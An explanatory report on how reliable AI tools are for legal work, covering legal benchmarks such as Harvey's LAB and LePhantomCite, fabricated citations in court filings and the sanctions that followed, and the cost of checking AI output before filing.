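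How a tool presents its output also affects the result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. This is probably because highlights leave the original text in front of the reader, while a careful reader has to check a summary against the original.

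The 2026 study tested a custom-built assistant with highlights and citations. People using it to review default judgments in debt cases, which courts issue when the person being sued does not respond, became faster and more accurate. The researchers believe this may be the first trial of a legal task to find significant, meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. That claim depends on treating accuracy separately from the broader quality grades in the earlier student trial.

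Results from working lawyers are less encouraging. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a user's own documents, and found problems in 66% of the answers, even though the tool had access to a small set of relevant briefs. The problems were hallucinations, omissions and failures to address the finer points of the legal context. An answer with a problem may still save time, so this figure does not contradict the trials, but it suggests that defenders would need to check most answers closely.

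### Long tasks and all-or-nothing grading

Most of these tests used short questions or single pieces of work. Since 2026, developers have also tested agents, models that work through many steps using tools such as file editors. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) on May 6, 2026. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes it as having more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law and over 75,000 grading criteria written by experts. In one task, the agent reads the contracts of a company that is for sale and reports on clauses that apply if the company changes owners.

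An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and pass rates are low. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran its own version of the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey had kept private. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the tasks, although it met 93.6% of the individual criteria. Thirteen of the 28 models passed no tasks.

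Arithmetic explains much of this difference. LAB has about 62 criteria per task. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a separate run of the private tasks dated November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria. If its failures were independent and each task had 62 criteria, the share of tasks it passed would be

0.963^62 = 0.097, or about 10%.

It actually passed 27.08% of tasks, the highest rate in that run, so its failures must have clustered in some of them. Under the same assumptions, a model would need to meet about 99.8% of the criteria to pass 90% of tasks.

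With a pass rate of 27%, some of the other 73% of the work may therefore still be useful. A lawyer might fix a missed criterion in a minute, or the omission might be serious enough to end the deal. Neither leaderboard includes lawyers, so they don't show how often a good associate would meet every criterion. The lawyers in Vals AI's February study passed between 50% and 80% of the checks on its tasks, which suggests that people would fail many LAB tasks too.

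The criteria can also be wrong. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Under all-or-nothing grading, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass, so these errors may have lowered the July scores.

Artificial Analysis later changed its scoring so that an agent fails any task if its work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis's *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* lists models released up to November 2026. The table compares those results with Vals AI's run, which had no separate hallucination check.

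| Model | Tasks passed, with hallucination check (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks passed, without the check (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 0.06 | 16.25% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 9.4% | 0.36 | 21.25% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 9.4% | 0.74 | 18.33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 0.75 | 5.00% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 12th in Vals AI's run, but its configuration with the most reasoning ranked second in the other company's. Its low hallucination rate is a likely reason, since Qwen4 Max and Grok 4.7 hallucinated more and scored far lower with the check. But the two companies used different software and grading models, and Claude Fable 5.2 does not fit the pattern. Two buyers who each saw only one of the tables could easily choose different models.

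Astra for Law 6.2, OpenAI's version of the model for legal work, ranked first with 20.8%. The company announced the result on November 17 under the title *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). The ranking is correct, but the headline omits that the model passed only about one task in five. Harvey, which made the test, is not neutral either. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) had named it among the customers that would be able to build products on Astra for Law.

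Vals AI's run of LAB does not measure how well agents find case law, because LAB supplies the documents an agent needs and Vals AI switched off internet access. Two other benchmarks of long tasks, OpenAI's GDPval (44 occupations) and APEX-Agents (professional services), cover more than law, so a high overall score on either is only weak evidence about legal work.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 problems in Chinese law, examining the steps agents took as well as their final answers. A language model checked each agent's work for 27 kinds of error, from invented statutes to skipped steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result but made at least one such error in 89.0% of its attempts. On average, 68% of attempts that answered an objective question correctly still contained an error about the law or its application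 to the facts.

The 89% figure would be much too high as an estimate for everyday legal work. Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six other models had each failed it all four times, and they counted omissions and faulty reasoning as hallucinations. Their finding about correct answers is more worrying, because a lawyer who checks only the conclusion may copy the faulty reasoning into a brief.

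### The cost of a public test

Guha, Zhang and colleagues explain in *There is no free benchmark* (*PNAS*, July 2026) why good public tests of legal AI are rare. Tests often need several lawyers to grade each answer, which is expensive. The law also varies by place and changes over time, so a question about eviction may have a different answer in the next county or the following year. A chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in California, by contrast, also shows it in Alabama. Publishing the questions risks letting them into later models' training data, but outsiders can't check a test if its questions are secret.

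Each group that might fund testing has a drawback. Sellers have the money and skill but can choose tasks that suit their products. Guha and colleagues cite Paxton AI, which advertised accuracy above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise when one case explicitly overruled another, and simple programs that only count words do it almost perfectly. Law firms know what lawyers need but compete with one another, so a firm that finds the best tool has reason not to share the result. Academics are more trusted but often lack money and access to the products, and repeating an old test on new models does little for their careers. Governments have a duty to the public but usually lack the technical staff to run tests.

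Guha and colleagues therefore make a separate proposal for each of three budgets. With the largest budget, a single body could run regular tests on private data, as NIST has done for facial recognition since 1994. With about a tenth as much, a coordinator could bring together public bodies to choose the tasks, academics to design the tests, and law firms to provide funding and graders. With a tenth of that, funders could pay for narrow tests of tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer, since they are the least able to judge the answers.

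Vals AI's two reports resemble the middle option and share a weakness that Guha and colleagues expect of it. Large firms supplied most of the questions, so the tasks reflect those firms' work more than the legal needs of a tenant facing eviction. Vals AI could stop sellers from withdrawing selectively by requiring them to commit to publication before they see their scores. Some might then refuse to enter, as Thomson Reuters at first refused to give the Stanford researchers access to its Westlaw tool. Law firms that subscribe to the products could test them without the sellers' help, if their contracts allow it.

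## Fabricated citations in court filings and the sanctions that followed

Some legal AI errors come to light without a benchmark, because people file the output in court and an opponent or a judge looks up the cases. A fabricated citation refers to a court decision that does not exist, or pairs the name of one case with the reference for another. Courts have responded with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case. The judges' orders describe in detail how people came to rely on false output, but they are a poor guide to how often the software fails.

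### From ChatGPT to the judge

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted a decision holding that bankruptcy proceedings suspend that limit. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened next.

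Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, used ChatGPT for legal research. One of the cases it gave him was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339. That citation refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which contains part of a different case. A chatbot writing without a database produces citations like any other text, by choosing likely words, so an invented citation looks just like a real one.

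Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had checked the style and grammar but had read none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but still did not suspect the software. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he remembered thinking. "Maybe it's unpublished." At some point he also looked for the full text of *Varghese* and found nothing, because the case did not exist, but he trusted ChatGPT over his own search.

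Castel could not find the cases either, and ordered the lawyers to produce them. On April 25 they submitted excerpts of invented opinions. The *Varghese* opinion began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a passenger who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed it was not authentic.

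The lawyers began to admit the truth only on May 25. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 (ABA Journal, *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*) and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as having written a fake opinion (Justia, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, 2023). He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply, so the sanction was partly for ten weeks of evasion. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, though they corrected the error themselves.

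Courts rely on opposing lawyers to catch fabricated citations, as Avianca's lawyers did, but opponents sometimes miss them or file their own. In a Mississippi lawsuit, both sides cited invented cases. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reported in June that the judge had removed lawyers after finding that both sides were using AI. An ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026) reports that courts have begun to admonish lawyers who fail to report fake citations in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, judges denied such lawyers their fees or other relief.

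### How many cases are known

The most widely used count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 149 cases in June 2025, 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

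Most of the entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's October 12 file. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants, 587 (39%) involved lawyers, and the rest involved experts, judges and others. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

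*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British collection by the barrister Matthew Lee, shows a similar majority. Of the 100 entries he had gathered by late October, 64% involved litigants without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the figures are not error rates.

The growth may have stopped. Charlotin's figures for 2026 are 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He told Robert that better models and tools were the main reason, and added, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

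Some of this decline probably reflects cases that haven't been added yet. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so it must have gained about 250 of those earlier cases afterwards. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. The database also depends on the effort of one person, Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Government in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that keeping it up was "starting to feel a bit too much".

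### Real cases with false quotations

Newer orders often concern subtler errors than those in *Mata*. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had prepared an appeal brief with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. The cases in the brief were real, but some of the quotations were false and some of the arguments were misleading. The lawyer had left "staff" to supervise the AI's work. In the passage LLRX reproduces, the court held that citing real cases "does not absolve him", because a lawyer must check every citation, whatever tool produced it.

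The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described the same trend that February. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief. One misstatement was that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award that it had in fact affirmed. Checking only that the cited cases existed would not have caught any of these errors.

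The lawyer first blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and could not find the quotations in any of them. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

People can also end up citing a fabricated case without using a chatbot. In England, a senior prosecutor from the Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *The Guardian*, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases affected by AI problems in England and Wales in 2026. In one,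 a dispute over $21 million, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

### From a reminder to six figures

Penalties vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a US appeals panel whose majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that someone had deleted the fake cases from a document but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, and it called this a cover-up.

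The largest sums are growing because opponents have learned to ask for the cost of exposing fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their false citations. Dollar figures in the database therefore mix fines with legal fees, and a high figure may reflect how many hours the other side's lawyers worked.

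Courts can also restrict a lawyer's work or end a case. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, according to Vaquill. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In New York, a federal judge threw out a case after a lawyer repeatedly submitted fake citations, according to an *Ars Technica* report quoted by Currier.

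Judges often give candour more weight than the number of fabrications. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with one brief but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Judges also tend to go easier on people without legal training. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over a year, six involving self-represented litigants, and found no large fines for non-lawyers.

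### Eight models and 92 prompts

Court orders cover only the filings that someone caught, but an experimenter can count every citation a model produces. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson did this in *Who Checks the Citations?*, which also tested citation-checking software. They started with court filings known to contain hallucinations and wrote the kind of prompts that might have produced them. One prompt describes a woman's finances and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a ruling that she must pay court fees.

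The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from an early GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so self-represented litigants were most likely to use these models. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

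A citation counted as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. For example, one model gave the reference 995 F.2d 348 for a case about grand jury subpoenas, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co*. False quotations and misdescribed rulings did not count, so the measure would have missed the errors in *Farris*.

The fabrication rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the lowest rate as their baseline, which makes the later rise look a little larger than it might otherwise. But the rise was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), and it contradicts the common assumption that each new model fabricates less than the last.

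Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Later decisions had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the typical case chosen by GPT-4o as few as 105 times. An obscure case may suit the client's facts better, but a judge is less likely to know it and a free database is less likely to have it. If a model doubles the number of citations while halving its error rate, the reader must check twice as many citations to find the same number of fabrications.

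These rates may not apply to ordinary legal requests, because the prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong. The experiment also stops at GPT-5.1, and several generations of models have appeared since. The best evidence on newer models comes from the legal AI company Harvey, which tested AI-written briefs and let the models search CourtListener in part of the test. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the strongest models still made mistakes with real cases, such as relying on decisions that courts had set aside. They also conceded points the client did not need to give up and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

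Hicks does not give a fabrication rate for these models to compare with GPT-5.1's 6.57%. Her description fits the pattern in *Farris*, where access to a database seems to prevent most invented cases but not the misuse of real ones. It also fits Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline, since the orders in his database mostly concern errors that a search can prevent.

### Why fabrications come in groups

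A small error rate per citation can mean a large risk per brief. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each has the same independent chance of being fabricated. At the mid-2024 rate of 1.23%, the chance of at least one fabrication is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)^20 = 0.22, or 22%.

At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, it is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 = 0.74, or 74%.

Fabrications in real filings are not independent of one another. One reason is that an invented opinion can cite other invented cases, as *Varghese* did in *Mata*. One of those cases, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, also appeared in the lawyers' own filing, with a citation that belongs to another case. A difficult legal question can also lead to several fabrications in one brief, because a model asked to support a position no court has adopted may invent several cases that adopt it. In *Fletcher*, four of the 16 false quotations were attributed to the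 same Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*.

Fabrications also cluster because people usually check either all of a filing's citations or none, and those who check none file every fabrication the model produced. Even a correction can contain fabrications if the person prepares it the same way. Masnick (2026) describes how lawyers for an American campaign group cited fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

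The chance that a brief contains a fabricated citation depends considerably on whether fabrications cluster. At a fabrication rate of 6.57%, briefs with 20 citations contain 1.3 fabrications on average. If fabrications occurred independently, 74% of these briefs would have at least one. If they all occurred in one brief out of five, only 20% would have any, but each affected brief would have six or seven.

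Briefs with many fabricated citations are much easier to catch than briefs with one. If seven of a brief's 20 citations are fabricated, an opponent who looks up three at random has a 75% chance of finding at least one fabrication. If only one is fabricated, the chance is 15%. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent briefs with one bad citation in an otherwise sound argument.

### What the orders cannot measure

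The orders prove that fabricated citations reach courts, that some lawyers file them unread, and that clients and opponents bear some of the consequences. The rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings have been prepared with AI. If 587 US entries came from 50,000 AI-assisted filings by lawyers, courts caught about one in 85, but if they came from five million, courts caught about one in 8,500. Both totals are hypothetical, and in either case the true rate would be higher because some fakes go unnoticed.

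Fabricated citations are better measured in science than in law. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 hallucinated citations. Researchers could do the same for law with a random sample of court filings. They would need older filings for comparison, since people also make mistakes. The Princeton team's checking software found more than ten slips by the original lawyers in appeal briefs from before 2022, such as a wrong volume number or a misspelled party.

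It is often unclear which software, if any, produced a fabricated citation. In Vaquill's analysis, 466 of the 587 entries for US lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 of the 117 entries that name a tool mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may only mean that more people use it. Lawyers do not always explain where the false material came from. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit sanctioned a lawyer for two nonexistent opinions and at least five false quotations without learning their source. The judges suspected AI but acknowledged that the lawyer might have made them up, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

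Compilers of AI incident lists can record a suspicion as fact. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not decide how the citations got there. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI incidents still listed the case, with generative AI as the system responsible.

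The orders are also weak evidence about the best systems available. Many involve free chatbots, and nearly all involve work that nobody checked properly. They would be a fair test of a claim that people can safely file a chatbot's output unread. We can learn much less from them about a paid research tool used by a lawyer who reads the cases, because that lawyer would usually remove the errors before filing.

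We also can't tell from these counts whether sanctions deter anyone. Entries involving US lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, after *Mata* had made headlines around the world. Some judges have concluded that small penalties do not work. But AI use was also growing, and the increase in entries might have been larger without the penalties.

### The signer and the seller

Courts consistently hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". The signer can check a citation before anyone else has to spend time on it, and checking whether a case exists is quick. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision. By 2026, the Fifth Circuit's view was that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

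The argument for also blaming sellers is that their promises about hallucination encouraged lawyers to rely on the output. Lawyers buy research products partly to save time on checking, and they save less if they must fully check every source. By Vaquill's count, between 30 and 40 of the 117 entries that name a tool mention a product sold to lawyers. That may overstate the share, because lawyers who used a respected product have more reason to name it to the judge.

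This argument fails for *Mata*. Schwartz filed two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam score and more than seven months before the general release of Lexis+ AI. He was using a general-purpose chatbot, and he had already searched for the case himself without finding it.

It is much stronger for *Farris*. The lawyer there used a product from Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw, which lawyers have long trusted for the text of court decisions. The cited cases were real, so checking only that they existed would have found nothing wrong. The court, as quoted by Vaquill, answered that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Thomson Reuters had also told users in its guidance to check the answers, so a lawyer who had read it had less reason to rely on the advertising.

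Both sides of the argument can be right, because they answer different legal questions. A judge deciding on sanctions asks whether the lawyer took proper care, and the seller is not a party to the case. The FTC asks whether a seller had evidence for its advertising, and the seller needs that evidence even if a customer was careless. A sanction against a lawyer therefore neither clears the seller nor proves that its claims were false.

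Self-represented litigants have the best excuse for relying on a chatbot. They have no legal training, often do not know that AI can invent cases, and may be unable to afford a commercial database, where a single search can cost up to $100. *Who Checks the Citations?* contrasts this with Canada, where a tribunal could expect people to verify a case with "a simple search on CanLII", a free national collection. An American without a lawyer who cannot find a case in a free database cannot be sure whether the case is fake or the database is incomplete.

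## Safeguards for professional use and what they cost

A court can sanction a lawyer for a false citation only after the citation has taken up the time of a judge and an opponent. Lawyers can guard against errors earlier, when they choose a product, while they draft, and before they file. These steps all take time or money, and using AI makes sense only if it saves more than they take.

### Testing a product before buying it

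A law firm can ask for evidence as a condition of buying. The contract could require the seller to hand over the questions, answers and grading rules behind any accuracy figure it advertises. The contract could also let the firm run its own test and share the results, so that other firms don't have to repeat the work.

Under Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the AI tool they use can and can't do. How much they must check depends on the tool, what they know about it, and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. The lawyer may not need to read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

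The smaller set still has to be fairly large. A tool that makes a serious mistake in 3% of its summaries would get 100 in a row right about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 = 0.048. A clean result on 100 contracts therefore makes an error rate above 3% unlikely, but the rate could easily be 2%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes a clean result on about 300 contracts. Checking those at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, which is practical for a large firm that can spread the work over thousands of contracts, but not for a solo practitioner.

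The result may also become outdated when the seller changes the product, as LexisNexis did before the Stanford results came out, so a buyer has reason to ask for notice of changes.

### Putting the source beside the answer

Software can speed up checking during drafting by linking each statement to the passage it is based on. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. Depositions are transcripts of witnesses answering lawyers' questions under oath before trial. The nine in the prototype average about 3,760 lines, so finding the basis for one sentence by hand can take a while.

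The prototype first uses a language model to list the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers. It then compares a summary with this list, marks facts that are missing or only partly covered, and checks whether each citation supports its sentence. In one example, a summary cited transcript lines for a $10 million life insurance policy. Those lines gave the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient and left the correction to the lawyer.

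Farzi and colleagues report no test with lawyers. One of the researchers works for Nextpoint, a legal software company that supported the project with a gift. A language model compiles the list of facts, so if it overlooks an important admission by the witness, the summary may omit it too, without any warning from the system.

The evidence is better for highlighting the source text, which cut reading time by 30% in the 2024 experiment with law students. Farzi and colleagues also cite Norkute and colleagues (2021), who found that highlighting the source of an AI summary increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time, though less editing is a benefit only if the experts still caught the mistakes.

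### The duty to check before filing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers in civil cases in US federal trial courts. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who presents a paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has a proper purpose and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports its legal claims. They also certify, to the same standard, that evidence supports its factual claims or is likely to after further investigation.

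A law firm normally shares responsibility when one of its lawyers breaks the rule. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, but a judge can act without that wait.

Opinion 512 is more specific than Rule 11, which does not define a reasonable inquiry into AI output. Under the opinion, lawyers must review the output's analysis and citations before submitting it to a court and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and a failure to cite controlling authority. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules, but each state decides what binds its own lawyers.

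In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or going to court. The sources it named include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would if they relied on a trainee's work.

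Checking a citation has to include reading the source, as one filing in *Ayinde* shows. The filing stated that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews a decision about homelessness, but the Act says that the council "may" do so. Anyone who confirmed only that the section exists would have missed the mistake.

### When checking takes longer than drafting saves

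Let T be the minutes a lawyer needs to draft a document by hand, D the minutes to draft it with AI, n the number of citations, and v the minutes needed to check each one. Then

time saved = T − (D + n·v).

Suppose a lawyer takes 240 minutes to read the cases and draft by hand, while drafting with AI takes 30 minutes and checking each citation takes eight. With 20 citations, the lawyer saves 240 − (30 + 160) = 50 minutes by using AI. With 30 citations, the lawyer loses 30 minutes, because checking alone takes 240. The break-even point is just over 26 citations.

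Faster drafting would barely help. Even if the AI wrote the draft instantly, the lawyer would only break even at 30 citations. Halving the checking time to four minutes per citation would turn the 30-minute loss into a 90-minute gain. Newer models tend to cite more cases per document, which adds checking time.

These figures leave out the time spent fixing mistakes. At GPT-5.1's average of 1.3 fabrications per 20 citations, the saving drops from 50 minutes to about ten if replacing each fabricated citation takes half an hour. Checking citations also cannot reveal an important case the AI left out. An hour of independent research to look for one would turn the original 50-minute saving into a ten-minute loss.

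Lawyers who bill by the hour gain less from the time saved. Under Opinion 512, they may charge only for the time they spend instructing the tool and reviewing its draft, so the client isn't billed for the 50 minutes saved.

### Why people skip checks

A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists, at one minute per case, saves 180 minutes on the 30-citation brief instead of losing 30 minutes, so the temptation to stop there is strong. *Who Checks the Citations?* lists three US cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking AI-generated citations carefully. But lawyers facing sanctions have a motive to offer a sympathetic excuse, and three cases can't show how common the problem is.

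Better tools could lead more lawyers to skip checking citations. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. When about a quarter of citations are fabricated, as with the GPT-3.5 models, a lawyer who checks a brief with 20 citations finds about five fabricated ones and has good reason to keep checking. At the mid-2024 rate of 1.23%, the same lawyer finds about one in every four briefs and may well stop. Judges would then see more fabricated citations in unchecked briefs from the better model than in fully checked briefs from the worse one.

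The claim that people check less as their tools improve is a prediction, because lawyers' excuses don't show whether it is true. Researchers could test it by planting the same errors in drafts from a reliable tool and an unreliable one, then counting how many errors lawyers catch in each.

### Software that looks for bad citations

Software could shorten the work by flagging the citations a lawyer should check first. LePhantomCite, the test set in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measures how well this works. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written text was common. The researchers planted errors in half of those 1,000. The remaining 300 excerpts are statements that language models generated about what a case decided, and only 42 of them are accurate.

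The table shows how many of each type of error two systems found. GPT-5 worked in the researchers' own software, which let it search CourtListener and the web. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the model Opus 4.8 and had similar access.

| Type of error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Cited an invented series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% |
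| Mismatched name | Paired one case's name with another's reference | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered the statement of what the court held | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The paper's abstract reports 84.4% recall and a 55.0% F1 score for GPT-5, while its conclusion gives a best F1 of 68.8%. The two figures are consistent because the higher one belongs to Claude Code. GPT-5's precision follows from its other two scores:

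precision = (0.550 × 0.844) / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.408, or about 41%.

Most of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. Claude Code had 76.1% precision but only 62.8% recall. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise 20. Dismissing GPT-5's additional false alarms at eight minutes each would take more than 13 hours, or about 38 minutes for each additional error it found. That time is worthwhile if the error is a misrepresented precedent, but not if it is a wrong page number.

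In real briefs, an even larger share of flags would be false alarms, because errors are rarer there than in LePhantomCite, where about a quarter of the citations contain errors. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 citations in a firm's drafts are wrong. If Claude Code flagged good and bad citations at the same rates as in the test, it would find about 13 of the errors and raise roughly 63 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

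According to the paper's conclusion, misrepresented content is the hardest type of error to detect, but five of the six systems with search tools were worse at detecting wrong page numbers. For many decisions, page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, so a more capable model would not solve this problem without better access.

Gaps in free databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. When CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document that cited the case.

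LePhantomCite is easier than real work in some ways. An invented series of law reports is easier to spot than most fabrications in real filings, though GPT-5 also caught every mismatched name, the type closest to *Varghese* in *Mata*. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even on these excerpts, GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps 29.5% of the time. Newer models may do better than either system.

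Scores are much higher on PARCEL, a benchmark with a narrower task. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and one claim about it. The models had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. On 3,396 claims about 85 decisions, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time and the worst 81%.

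Accuracy and F1 scores are not directly comparable, and the models had much less to do in PARCEL than in LePhantomCite, because they did not have to find the decision or pick the claim out of a brief. A lawyer may therefore get more reliable help by giving the software the text of the cited case than by asking it to check a whole brief.

The models did worst on claims that a decision did not address, marking 15.4% of them as supported, compared with 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted. Recent court orders describe a similar error, in which a lawyer cites a real case for something the judges never held.

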